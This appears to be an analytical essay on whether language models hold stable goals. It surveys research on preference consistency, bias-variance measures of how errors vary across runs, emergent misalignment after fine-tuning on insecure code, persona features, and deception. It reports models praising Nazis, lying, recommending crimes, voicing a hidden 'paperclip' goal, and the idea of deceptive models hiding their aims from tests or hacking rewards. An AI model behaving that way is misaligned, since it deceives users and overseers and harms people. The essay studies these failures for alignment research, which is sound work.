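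Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such mixtures in seven open models. The models compared jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Under the rule tested, strong stochastic transitivity, if x usually beats y and y usually beats z, then x should beat z at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the choices broke this rule by more than sampling error could explain. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues held the prompt and the order of options fixed.

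They conclude that no single ranking with noise can explain the choices. But the rule holds only if the noise is equally large for every item, and Mazeika and colleagues let it vary. Suppose the scores of x, y and z have means of 1.1, 0.1 and 0, with a variance of 1 for x and z and 0 for y. Then x beats y 84% of the time and y beats z 54% of the time, but x beats z only 78% of the time. A single ranking with noise can therefore break the rule.

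A full cycle is stronger evidence. The outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time whatever the variances, so no single ranking produces a cycle. Chawla and colleagues report one in GPT-OSS 20B. When the model had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Mixtures of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. In the moral dilemmas, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's required the equivalent of nearly five. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models may contain many perspectives absorbed from their training data. This would be a version of the third reading of "unpredictable goal", in which the goal changes from run to run. But OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations also required several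 rankings, even though there is only one right order, so extra rankings can reflect different patterns of error as well as different values. To show that a run has its own values, a researcher would need to ask several questions within that run and check whether the answers follow the same ranking.

### From stated preferences to actions

If a model's stated preferences are more than a way of answering questionnaires, they should predict what it does elsewhere. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, then inferred a second ranking from their choices in detailed dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the rankings was about 0.2 when the model had to choose every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the researchers let the model answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions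 and excluded those answers.

So some stated preferences do carry over, and forcing models to choose between nearly equal options can hide this. But when the models could decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Because so few choices were left, the low correlation is weak evidence that the two rankings conflict.

The dilemmas were still hypothetical. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used simplified medical diagnoses. They asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease and, separately, what decision to make. From the answers, they inferred how bad the model considered a missed diagnosis compared with a false alarm. The decisions were substantially, but not perfectly, consistent with such a trade-off. The models' own descriptions of their trade-offs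 matched their decisions poorly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that preferences fitted to models' answers mispredicted their choices in games. The errors about the model's own payoff were the most consistent.

Wang and colleagues also made models start or complete the task they chose. After correcting for order bias, they found preferences that all 20 models shared, such as avoiding questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Many models also chose the shorter of two tasks more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. Because these choices determined what the models did next, they are better evidence than answers to hypothetical questions.

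Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's preferences would affect the quality of its work. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Other models then judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome was tied to each text.

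The texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The models were capable of better work, since adding a direct instruction to make an effort produced the better text 76.8% of the time. They did write worse when the prize would fund something generally harmful. Those texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts whose prompt named no sponsor or outcome.

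The experiment tests only one way a preference might matter, and a conscientious professional might work equally hard for any client, regardless of preference. The same rankings predicted unseen choices very well, so the experiment doesn't show that they were noise. But someone who wants an outcome will usually put in more effort to get it, and these models' rankings had no detectable effect on their effort.

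## Wrong answers that differ from run to run

A model answers the same exam question 30 times and gets it wrong 12 times. If all 12 wrong answers are the same, they have a consistent cause, which could be a misconception or, more worryingly, an aim that conflicts with the user's. If they are scattered over the other options, a single conflicting aim explains them poorly.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use this contrast to ask how very capable AI systems will fail. Such systems might consistently pursue a goal nobody intended, or they might be a "hot mess", whose failures serve no goal and look more like industrial accidents. In a blog post about the research, Hägele and colleagues imagine a nuclear power plant melting down because the AI that intended to run it got distracted by French poetry.

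### A survey of hot messes

The idea comes from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the team, who proposed in 2023 that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. He tested this with a small survey, for which four people listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five people ranked the 60 entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, considering, among other things, how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour. None of the judges knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

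The 11 people surveyed agreed much less about coherence than about intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that a clever creature may look incoherent only because we don't understand its plans, much as a weak chess player may mistake Kasparov's queen sacrifice for a blunder. He also acknowledged that an entity can become more effective while becoming less coherent. If its abilities grow tenfold while the share it devotes to its main goal halves, it still devotes five times as much ability to that goal as before. For a similar reason, *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, a reply to the survey, recommends asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is.

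### Splitting error into bias and variance

To replace opinions with measurements, Hägele and colleagues used a standard statistical method that splits error into bias and variance. Suppose a kitchen scale weighs a 500-gram bag of flour many times. If it always shows 510 grams, its average squared error is 100, all of it bias. If it shows 490 half the time and 510 the other half, the average reading is exactly right, but the average squared error is still 100, all of it variance.

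Most errors are a mixture. Let f be the result of one run, m the average over all runs, and y the correct value. Since f − y = (f − m) + (m − y), squaring gives

(f − y)² = (f − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(f − m)(m − y)

The last term averages to zero over many runs, because f is above m as much as it is below it. What remains is

error = bias² + variance

where bias² is (m − y)² and variance is the average of (f − m)². Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors, so questions with large errors count for more.

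Statisticians usually study how a model's predictions vary when they retrain it on different data. Here the model stays the same, and the variation comes from sampling and, in some tests, from changes to the prompt.

### Three models and one question

We can apply this to a four-option question by writing each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the rest. If the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the model answers (0, 1, 0, 0), two of the numbers are off by 1, so the squared error is 2.

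Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Its average error is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Its average answer is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), so bias² is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The remaining 0.18 is variance, and the error-incoherence is 0.18/0.2 = 0.9. The table compares this model with three others.

| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
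| Always the same wrong answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A uniform guess | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right 90% of the time, with one recurring wrong answer | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Right 90% of the time, with errors spread over three wrong answers | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |

When the last two models err, one always gives the same wrong answer and the other gives varying ones, yet their scores are almost equal. The uniform guesser, which favors no answer, scores lower than either. If a model has one recurring wrong answer that it gives with probability e, its error-incoherence is 1 − e. The score therefore rises as the error becomes rarer, even though the error is just as consistent.

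A high score therefore does not show that a rare error is undirected, and it does not measure whether the errors within one run fit together. Deliberate randomness can also produce the same score as aimless guessing. If we count the attacked server as the right answer, a guard who inspects each of four servers with equal probability scores 0.5, like the guesser, although the guard is randomising for a reason.

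### What changes when models state probabilities

These numbers do not carry over directly to the main results. For those, Hägele and colleagues asked the leading commercial models to give a probability for each option rather than pick one, and measured error as −log f(right), where f(right) is the probability given to the right answer. This error also splits into bias and variance, but the average prediction is a geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, converting back, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

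Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to the right answer and 10% to one wrong answer in every run. These probabilities don't vary, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that picked single answers at those rates would have an error-incoherence of 0.9 under squared error, as in the table. Asking for probabilities lets a model show uncertainty without changing its answer from run to run, so any remaining variance is more informative. The team also tried ordinary multiple choice and squared error, and reports the same general patterns.

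### Thirty runs of every question

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025. With few exceptions, each model attempted each task at least 30 times.

| Test | Task | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on advanced science and general knowledge | The right option |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing 500 reported software problems | Passing all the unit tests, which are small automatic checks of the code |
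| Model-written evaluations | Questions about matters such as being disconnected | The answer labelled as safe |

For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 runs consisted of three samples with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt. The measured variance therefore combines random sampling with sensitivity to the prompt, two effects that there was reason to separate in the preference experiments. The team checked the sample size by taking 100 samples per question from o3-mini, and found that the averages over all questions stabilized at about 30 samples per question. Estimates for single questions may still be unreliable.

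In the software test, error-incoherence for a single unit test is the chance that a new run would pass where an earlier one failed. If a repair passes the unit test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, bias² is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p), so the variance divided by the error is p. Over many tests, error-incoherence is an average of these chances, with more weight on tests that fail often. This is useful to someone deciding whether to run an agent again, but it doesn't show why the first run failed.

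### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by how many tokens a model spent reasoning about them, or by how many actions it took in the software test. For every model, variance made up a larger share of the error in the groups with longer runs, but the size of the increase differed between models. In the software test, o4-mini's share started highest and rose gently, while o3-mini's started lowest and rose most steeply.

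The safety questions are weaker evidence, because the team showed multiple-choice results only for question sets with noticeable trends. For open-ended versions, which have no single right answer, the team converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the lists varied. They usually varied more with longer reasoning. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every sample, but the team chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

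The arithmetic in the table does not explain why error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning. In the table, error-incoherence falls as accuracy falls, and models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer. The table alone would therefore lead us to expect error-incoherence to fall with length.

Difficulty is a more natural explanation, since models reason longer about harder questions. To control for difficulty, the team split each question's samples at the median reasoning length, and each software task's runs at the median number of actions. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although both halves were about equally accurate.

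This comparison holds the question constant but leaves other explanations open. A short line of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to almost any of them. Longer runs would then produce more varied answers with any model, because of the structure of the question. A model may also reason for longer in the runs where it is uncertain, so that uncertainty causes both the length and the variety.

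Another of the team's experiments supports this caution. When they increased the reasoning budget in the models' settings, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. We would expect it to rise if length itself made errors less consistent. The researchers suggest that a larger budget may help models notice and correct mistakes. To look for signs of this, they counted how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" in their reasoning, which might mark a change of mind, but the results were inconclusive. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU more frequent use was associated with higher error-incoherence.

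So a long run is a good sign that a model's errors will vary, but these experiments do not show that making a model think longer causes the variation.

### Averaging away the variance

Combining several runs reduces variance but does not change bias. The team took 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, as theory predicts.

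The same happens to the model that is right 90% of the time. Averaging nine of its answers reduces the variance from 0.18 to 0.02 but leaves bias² at 0.02. Error-incoherence drops from 0.9 to 0.5, because half of the remaining error is systematic. The model itself has not changed, so the drop cannot reflect a more consistent aim. The method is also hard to apply to agents. For example, an agent's first attempt at running a power plant changes the plant, so nobody can average nine attempts from the same starting point.

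### Larger models

The hot mess hypothesis predicts that more capable models will make less consistent errors. Hägele and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, grouping MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors were more consistent on the easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the team describes this last trend as noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 did not. Reasoning length predicted how inconsistent the errors were much better than model size did.

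Part of the trend on hard questions may come from the formula. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out a problem that arises when models pick single answers instead of stating probabilities. Each run then gives one option a probability of 1 and the rest 0. Since the logarithm of 0 is infinite, the software replaces 0 with a tiny number. The geometric mean of the runs then puts almost all the probability on the most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias is close to zero and the formula counts all the remaining error as variance, so a model that is right eight times and wrong once scores 1.000.

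If the most common answer is wrong, the score is lower. Giving the right answer almost no probability carries a large penalty, L, of about 27.6. A model that picks one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time has an error of 0.6L. Its bias term is 0.2L and its variance is 0.4L, so it scores 0.67. If a larger model reverses these proportions and is right 60% of the time, it scores almost exactly 1, although it still gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time.

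A larger model has the most room to go from usually wrong to usually right on hard questions, and that change alone could raise the score there. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* repeated the comparison and found that the original measure was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest, but four alternative measures fell with size in every family. Squared error has a milder form of the same problem, as the 1 − e formula showed, so the agreement between the team's two measures does not rule the problem out.

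### A network trained to go downhill

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function was

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

This describes a bowl in four dimensions with its lowest point at b. The matrix A makes the bowl curve 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, so going straight to the bottom is difficult. The training data consisted of 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned to predict each step as a string of digits.

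The team then started each network at 4,096 different points and let it take 2,048 steps. Bias measured how far the average end point was from the bottom, and variance measured how widely the end points spread around that average. Both fell as network size increased, but bias fell much faster. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long series of steps.

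However, the networks ran at temperature zero, so the variance here is between starting points, not between repeated runs from the same point. A large share of variance in this experiment can therefore occur even when the fault is very regular. Suppose a network always stops one unit short of the bottom, whichever side it starts from. If the starting points are evenly spread, the end points average out to the bottom itself. The bias is then zero and the error-incoherence is 1, although the network fails in the same way every time.

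### The dispute over "coherence"

Soon after publication, RobertM responded on the forum LessWrong with *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He mainly objected to the word "incoherence", which the original version of the paper used without "error" in front of it. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent works against itself or cannot keep to a plan. The paper's measure is only the share of a model's error that varies between runs. RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. At least 99.9% of its error is variance, but it makes hardly any errors, so its high incoherence score does not rule out that it could competently pursue a harmful goal. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent.

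One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The measure does not cover how many errors a model makes or whether errors within a single run are related. The team adopted "error-incoherence" and revised the blog post to call the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures and to say that the method needs tasks with well-defined answers.

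The researcher who defended the paper disagreed that the low-bias example is irrelevant to safety. The researcher argued that if such a model did pursue an unintended goal, the goal would probably differ between copies of the model and over time, which is safer than many copies pursuing the same one. This is reasonable for errors that are truly scattered, but it does not cover the model with one recurring wrong answer, whose rare failures are all the same despite its score of 0.9.

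RobertM objects that the paper assumes models do not hide their aims. The defence was that a deceptive model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want, which counts as bias. But this holds only if the deception affects the answers that the researchers score. A model that answered every test question correctly while waiting for an opportunity to pursue its hidden aim would have neither bias nor variance on the test.

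Another argument is that systems with goals are hard to create. Hägele and colleagues write that, among all systems that change over time, those that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero", which roughly means that picking systems at random would never turn one up. RobertM replies, quoting an answer from Claude Opus 4.5, that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and that developers train models rather than pick them at random. The defending researcher accepts the comparison and says the point is that every interesting property takes work to produce. But if having the right goal and pursuing it effectively are both rare among possible systems, their rarity is no reason to expect training to produce one before the other.

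RobertM notes that as Gemma 3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on four of the five groups of questions, and only slightly less consistent on the hardest group. The researchers replied that size did not reliably make errors more consistent, while the relationship with task length was very robust. Since more capable models take on longer tasks, the researchers still expect those models' failures to vary more. They add that companies try to reduce a model's total error and do not particularly try to change how much of it is bias. Even if models become excellent at reaching goals, it therefore remains an open question how much of their remaining error will be bias.

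A model can make systematic errors because it departs from its training objective or because the objective was not what the developers meant. Hägele and colleagues believe the second problem hardly affected their tests, which had clear right answers. But they expect it to dominate, as models improve, wherever developers reward the wrong thing. They therefore limit their conclusion and recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developers did not intend.

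### Newer agents

Later models still vary between runs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave leading agents difficult programming tasks with partial credit and ran each task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Despite these similar rates, Opus's score on a task varied more between runs, with an average standard deviation of 13.6 points compared with 7.3 for Astra. Opus solved 47 tasks at least once but only nine in all five runs, which leaves 38 that it solved in some runs but not others. Astra had 21 such tasks.

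Claude Fable 5.1 was the least consistent on individual tasks, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, but its total score changed less between repetitions than any other model's because its good and bad runs on different tasks cancelled out. A stable total score can therefore hide large variation in an agent's results on individual tasks.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also found that agents often fail at tasks they can solve, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. It suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but took them in different orders. The different orders alone would be consistent with pursuing a steady goal by varied routes, but the agents also did not succeed reliably.

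### Whether the wrong answers agree

Since error-incoherence hardly separates a recurring mistake from scattered ones, a more direct test is to look only at the wrong answers and see whether they match. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measures this with a collision index, the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer:

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

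Here n is the number of wrong samples and n_a is the number that gave the answer a. If eight of ten wrong samples agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, C is 56/90, or 0.62. If the ten split four, three and three, C is 24/90, or 0.27.

The researchers predicted in advance that models trained to reason at length would score above 0.45 on a set of maths problems and that other models would score below it. All eight models matched the prediction. Reasoning models make fewer errors, and those errors might come from unusual problems, so the researchers also compared the two kinds of model only on problems where both had erred at least twice. The reasoning models' wrong answers agreed more in all nine comparisons, by a median of 0.124.

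*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), which used two sets of multiple-choice questions and 20 samples per question, also found that wrong answers fell on one option more often than they would under uniform guessing. This happened especially in models built for reasoning, even when the written reasoning differed from run to run. A majority vote, the usual way to remove random errors, can then make a wrong answer look well supported.

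These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues, because a model can be right in most runs, so that nearly all its error counts as variance, and still give the same wrong answer whenever it fails. But a recurring wrong answer need not serve a goal either. A model that often fails to convert miles to kilometres will keep giving the same wrong distance without aiming for it. There would be more reason to suspect a goal if the model's mistakes on many unrelated questions all had the same effect, such as sparing it further work, and became rarer once they no longer had that effect.

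## A model that misbehaves in only some runs

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 ordinary requests for help with Python programming, paired with answers whose code had security flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts that the model afterwards sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment.

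The misbehaviour appears in only a fraction of answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports alignment scores from 0 to 100 for answers to eight of the original open-ended questions, and counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. A model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a model trained on secure code. The difference in their average scores varied widely by question. The insecure model scored 32 points lower than the secure one when asked for its wish, but the gap was under 3 points when a user said they were bored.

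The secure model, one of the controls, shows that training on code is not enough to cause the effect. In another control, the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that the resulting model did not become broadly misaligned, although it had learned from the same flawed code.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four model families, with 30 samples for each of the eight questions. GPT-4.1's average score fell from 93 to 42 after training on insecure code but was 94 after training on secure code. Qwen3's average fell from 93 to 61 after insecure code and from 93 to 82 after secure code, so some of the drop probably came from fine-tuning itself.

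### What the training changes

Training on data other than code can also cause broad misbehaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a user who needed money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also caused broad misbehaviour, though a reward carries much less information than a written example. The team infers that broad misbehaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

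To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning and tested each by steering, which means adding the feature to the model's activity or subtracting it. The feature they call "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In text from before fine-tuning, the feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

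Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature caused a well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning also weakens an "assistant persona" feature, according to OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*. This feature is less active in misaligned models, and restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1%.

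The change can be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), 40 examples were enough to realign Qwen2.5-14B, and a second attempt to misalign it then largely failed. But the repair may be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* found that after common remedies, such as mixing in harmless data, models could behave well when asked simple questions and still misbehave when the context contained certain cues.

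These experiments support the idea that fine-tuning strengthens a disposition the model acquired from stories and other text. They do not explain why the disposition appears in one answer and not in the next.

### A fresh chance or a different character

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives a hostile answer 20% of the time. Each answer may have an independent 20% chance of being hostile, or the model may take on a hostile character in 20% of runs and keep it throughout. A tester who asks one question per run cannot tell these apart. If the tester asks five questions in the same conversation, all five answers will be hostile in about 0.03% of runs (0.2^5) if the chances are independent, and in 20% of runs if the character lasts.

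Intermediate cases are also possible. Suppose that in a fifth of runs the model takes on a character that is hostile 60% of the time, and in the other runs it takes on one that is hostile 10% of the time. The overall rate of hostility is still 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%.

| | Fresh chance at each answer | Characters that differ in degree | One character for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers hostile | 0.03% | 1.6% | 20% |
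| No hostile answers | 33% | 47% | 80% |
| Second answer hostile after a hostile first | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Second answer hostile after a normal first | 20% | 15% | 0% |

Every column averages one hostile answer per run, so the columns can't be told apart by their average rate. The difference matters because an agent that is hostile at one step in five will often undo its own harm, while one that is hostile for a whole run could carry out a plan.

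However, as in the secret-number game described earlier, runs with the same prompt have no hidden differences until the decoder draws the first token that differs. So "a different character for the whole run" must mean that an early draw produces hostile text and the model, which takes that text as input, then produces more of it.

A researcher could test this by taking a run that began with a hostile answer, replacing that answer with a normal one from another run, and asking the remaining questions. If the later answers become normal, the first hostile answer was causing the later ones. If 20% of the later answers are hostile whichever answer comes first, each answer is independent of the others. Asking the five questions in separate conversations would not distinguish these cases, because the answers would be independent in both. Even a model that stays in character within a conversation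 would then give five hostile answers only 0.03% of the time.

No one seems to have published a measurement of this clustering in emergently misaligned models. The closest measurement covers milder faults in ordinary chatbots. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models flatter users, claim human experiences or otherwise encourage unhealthy attachment. The study continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges, with another model playing the user. A later reply broke a given rule in 82.4% of cases when the first reply had broken it, compared with 45.9% when the first reply had not.

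So one bad answer does predict more, but the reason may be the user's message. If half of all opening messages provoked flattery in 90% of replies and the other half in 10%, with a fresh draw at each reply, a flattering first reply would be followed by another 82% of the time, and a clean one by flattery 18% of the time, even though no character lasted through the run. Huang and colleagues pooled many different messages, so their result cannot rule this out. A proper test would repeat the same conversation many times.

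The same caution applies to fine-tuned models, whose misbehaviour varies widely between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activity on a question before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answers to that question would be afterwards.

Other results fit poorly with the idea that fine-tuning just swaps one stable character for another. Costa and Vicente had models fill in a moral questionnaire while playing each of 100 personas, and asked every question ten times at a temperature of 0.1. Their measure of how well a model repeated its answers fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss was not specific to harmful data. But the insecure code produced larger swings. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-4o's ratings for the same persona and question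 differed by four or more points in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure training, compared with 2 after secure training and none before fine-tuning. These ratings came from separate calls, so they do not measure clustering either.

The supposed character's behavior and self-description also do not always match. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned.

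### Twenty questions without an object

Murray Shanahan and colleagues had already argued in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot does not settle on one character. They compare it to the player in twenty questions who thinks of an object for the other to guess by asking yes-or-no questions. A person playing honestly picks an object at the start, but a language model asked to do so only outputs text saying it has.

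Suppose the user learns that the object is not alive, is smaller than a car and makes a sound, then gives up and asks what it was. The model says it was a violin. If the user regenerates the answer, the model may say it was an alarm clock. Both objects fit the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as keeping a set of possible objects "in superposition", which each answer narrows. They add that this does not mean the model explicitly represents the objects.

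*Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the idea into a classroom game, cites a version that the physicist John Archibald Wheeler described. In that version, the people answering have not agreed on a word, and each only has to avoid contradicting earlier answers. A word emerges anyway, and the guesser's questions help determine it.

On the role-play account, characters work the same way as objects. An opening such as "What is your wish?" fits a kind assistant, a sarcastic one or a villain, and each sentence the model writes rules out some of these characters. A hostile first answer leaves mostly hostile characters, which would produce roughly the clustering in the table's right-hand column.

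Shkolnikov ran a version of the secret-number game on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and the choices they later reported were spread over all ten options. But when the prompt named a secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, and when a sampled choice was added to the text, they followed it in about 99% of continuations. A hostile tone is less definite than a number, so a hostile answer may constrain what the model writes next much less.

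### How training selects a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, develop the role-play account into a theory of training. A model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Post-training then refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. In the formal version of *the persona selection model*, training updates a probability distribution over characters, much as evidence updates a belief:

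P(character | example) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | request, character)

Suppose a malicious character starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and would put a security flaw in its code 90% of the time, while a competent assistant would do so 10% of the time. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by nine. After four flawed answers, the odds have risen from 1:999 to 6,561:999, a probability of 87%. If the user asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so the odds would not change. This explains why requested flaws did not lead to broader misbehavior in the control.

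By the same arithmetic, the malicious character should be practically certain after 6,000 examples, yet most of the model's answers are normal. Perhaps another character fits the data equally well, such as an assistant that is careless about security but helpful in everything else. Training on flawed code cannot change the odds between two characters that are equally likely to write it. If the odds of malicious to careless were 1:4 before training, they would still be 1:4 afterward, and the model would act maliciously in about 20% of runs. Real training may not follow this rule so neatly, and Marks and colleagues themselves think it is probably too strong to treat fine-tuning as only an update of this kind.

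They do hold that training leaves a distribution, so chance and context still affect which version of the Assistant appears in a run. A more specific context leaves less to chance. In *Stable Personas* (2026), where the prompt told models which character to play, differences between repeated conversations made up only about 7% of the variation in scores.

### Whose goal it would be

A model that plays a helpful assistant in four runs and a saboteur in the fifth looks like the best case so far for a goal that changes from run to run.

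The evidence from emergent misalignment is not strong enough to show a changing goal. Praising Nazis, misstating a fact and recommending a robbery share a nasty tone, but they do not bring about a shared result. They are signs of a bad character, and a person can be spiteful without working towards anything. To show a changing goal, researchers would have to give these models tasks lasting many steps. In the runs where a model took a harmful route, they would then have to block that route and see whether the model looked for another.

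Even a positive result would not show whose goal it was. Marks and colleagues compare a model to an author. In their example, a base model continues a story in which a man named David writes a colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself. David's goal in the story does not imply that the model wants the job.

In their most striking example, they began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock goal of dangerous AI in fiction. They find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded any such goal. The model filled in a familiar goal because the opening words implied that it had a secret one.

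They set out several views of where an assistant's goals might reside:

- On the *operating system* view, the model only runs the simulation, and all goals belong to the characters in it.
- On the *router* view, the model also has a simple mechanism that selects characters, and this mechanism can serve an aim that none of them has. For instance, it might keep switching to whichever character holds the user's attention.
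- On the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, the model itself has alien goals and plays the Assistant as a mask.

On the operating system view, a goal that varied with the character would belong to the character and would only be attributed to the model. On the shoggoth view, the model's own goal could stay the same while the characters changed. Marks and colleagues do not think present evidence settles the matter.

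In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The text stopped just before the result, during the user's turn, so the model was not speaking as the Assistant. It continued with the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. The effect held across many versions of the message, with heads and tails swapped, while the base model usually gave the two sides about equal probability.

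So post-training had left a preference that affected what the model wrote even outside the Assistant's lines. This is evidence against a strict separation between the character and the model. It is far from proof of a hidden agent, because a habit of writing what suits the Assistant could have spread to nearby text.

### What a deceptive answer leaves open

Shkolnikov makes a more general argument against inferring a system's own goals from what it does. It concerns deception but applies equally to hostility.

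1. Training and the input determine the scores that a model gives its possible responses. Sampling affects which response occurs.
2. Sampling supplies no objective, because the draw does not depend on what any response would achieve.
3. An objective that shows up in the scores may come from the prompt, the training data or the software that keeps calling the model.
4. These outside sources are enough to explain the deceptive behaviour seen so far.
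5. Such behaviour therefore does not establish that the system has an objective of its own.

Shkolnikov calls this an identifiability problem because different causes would produce the same observations. The experiments show how much researchers can learn about the cause by changing the situation and measuring the model's preference before sampling.

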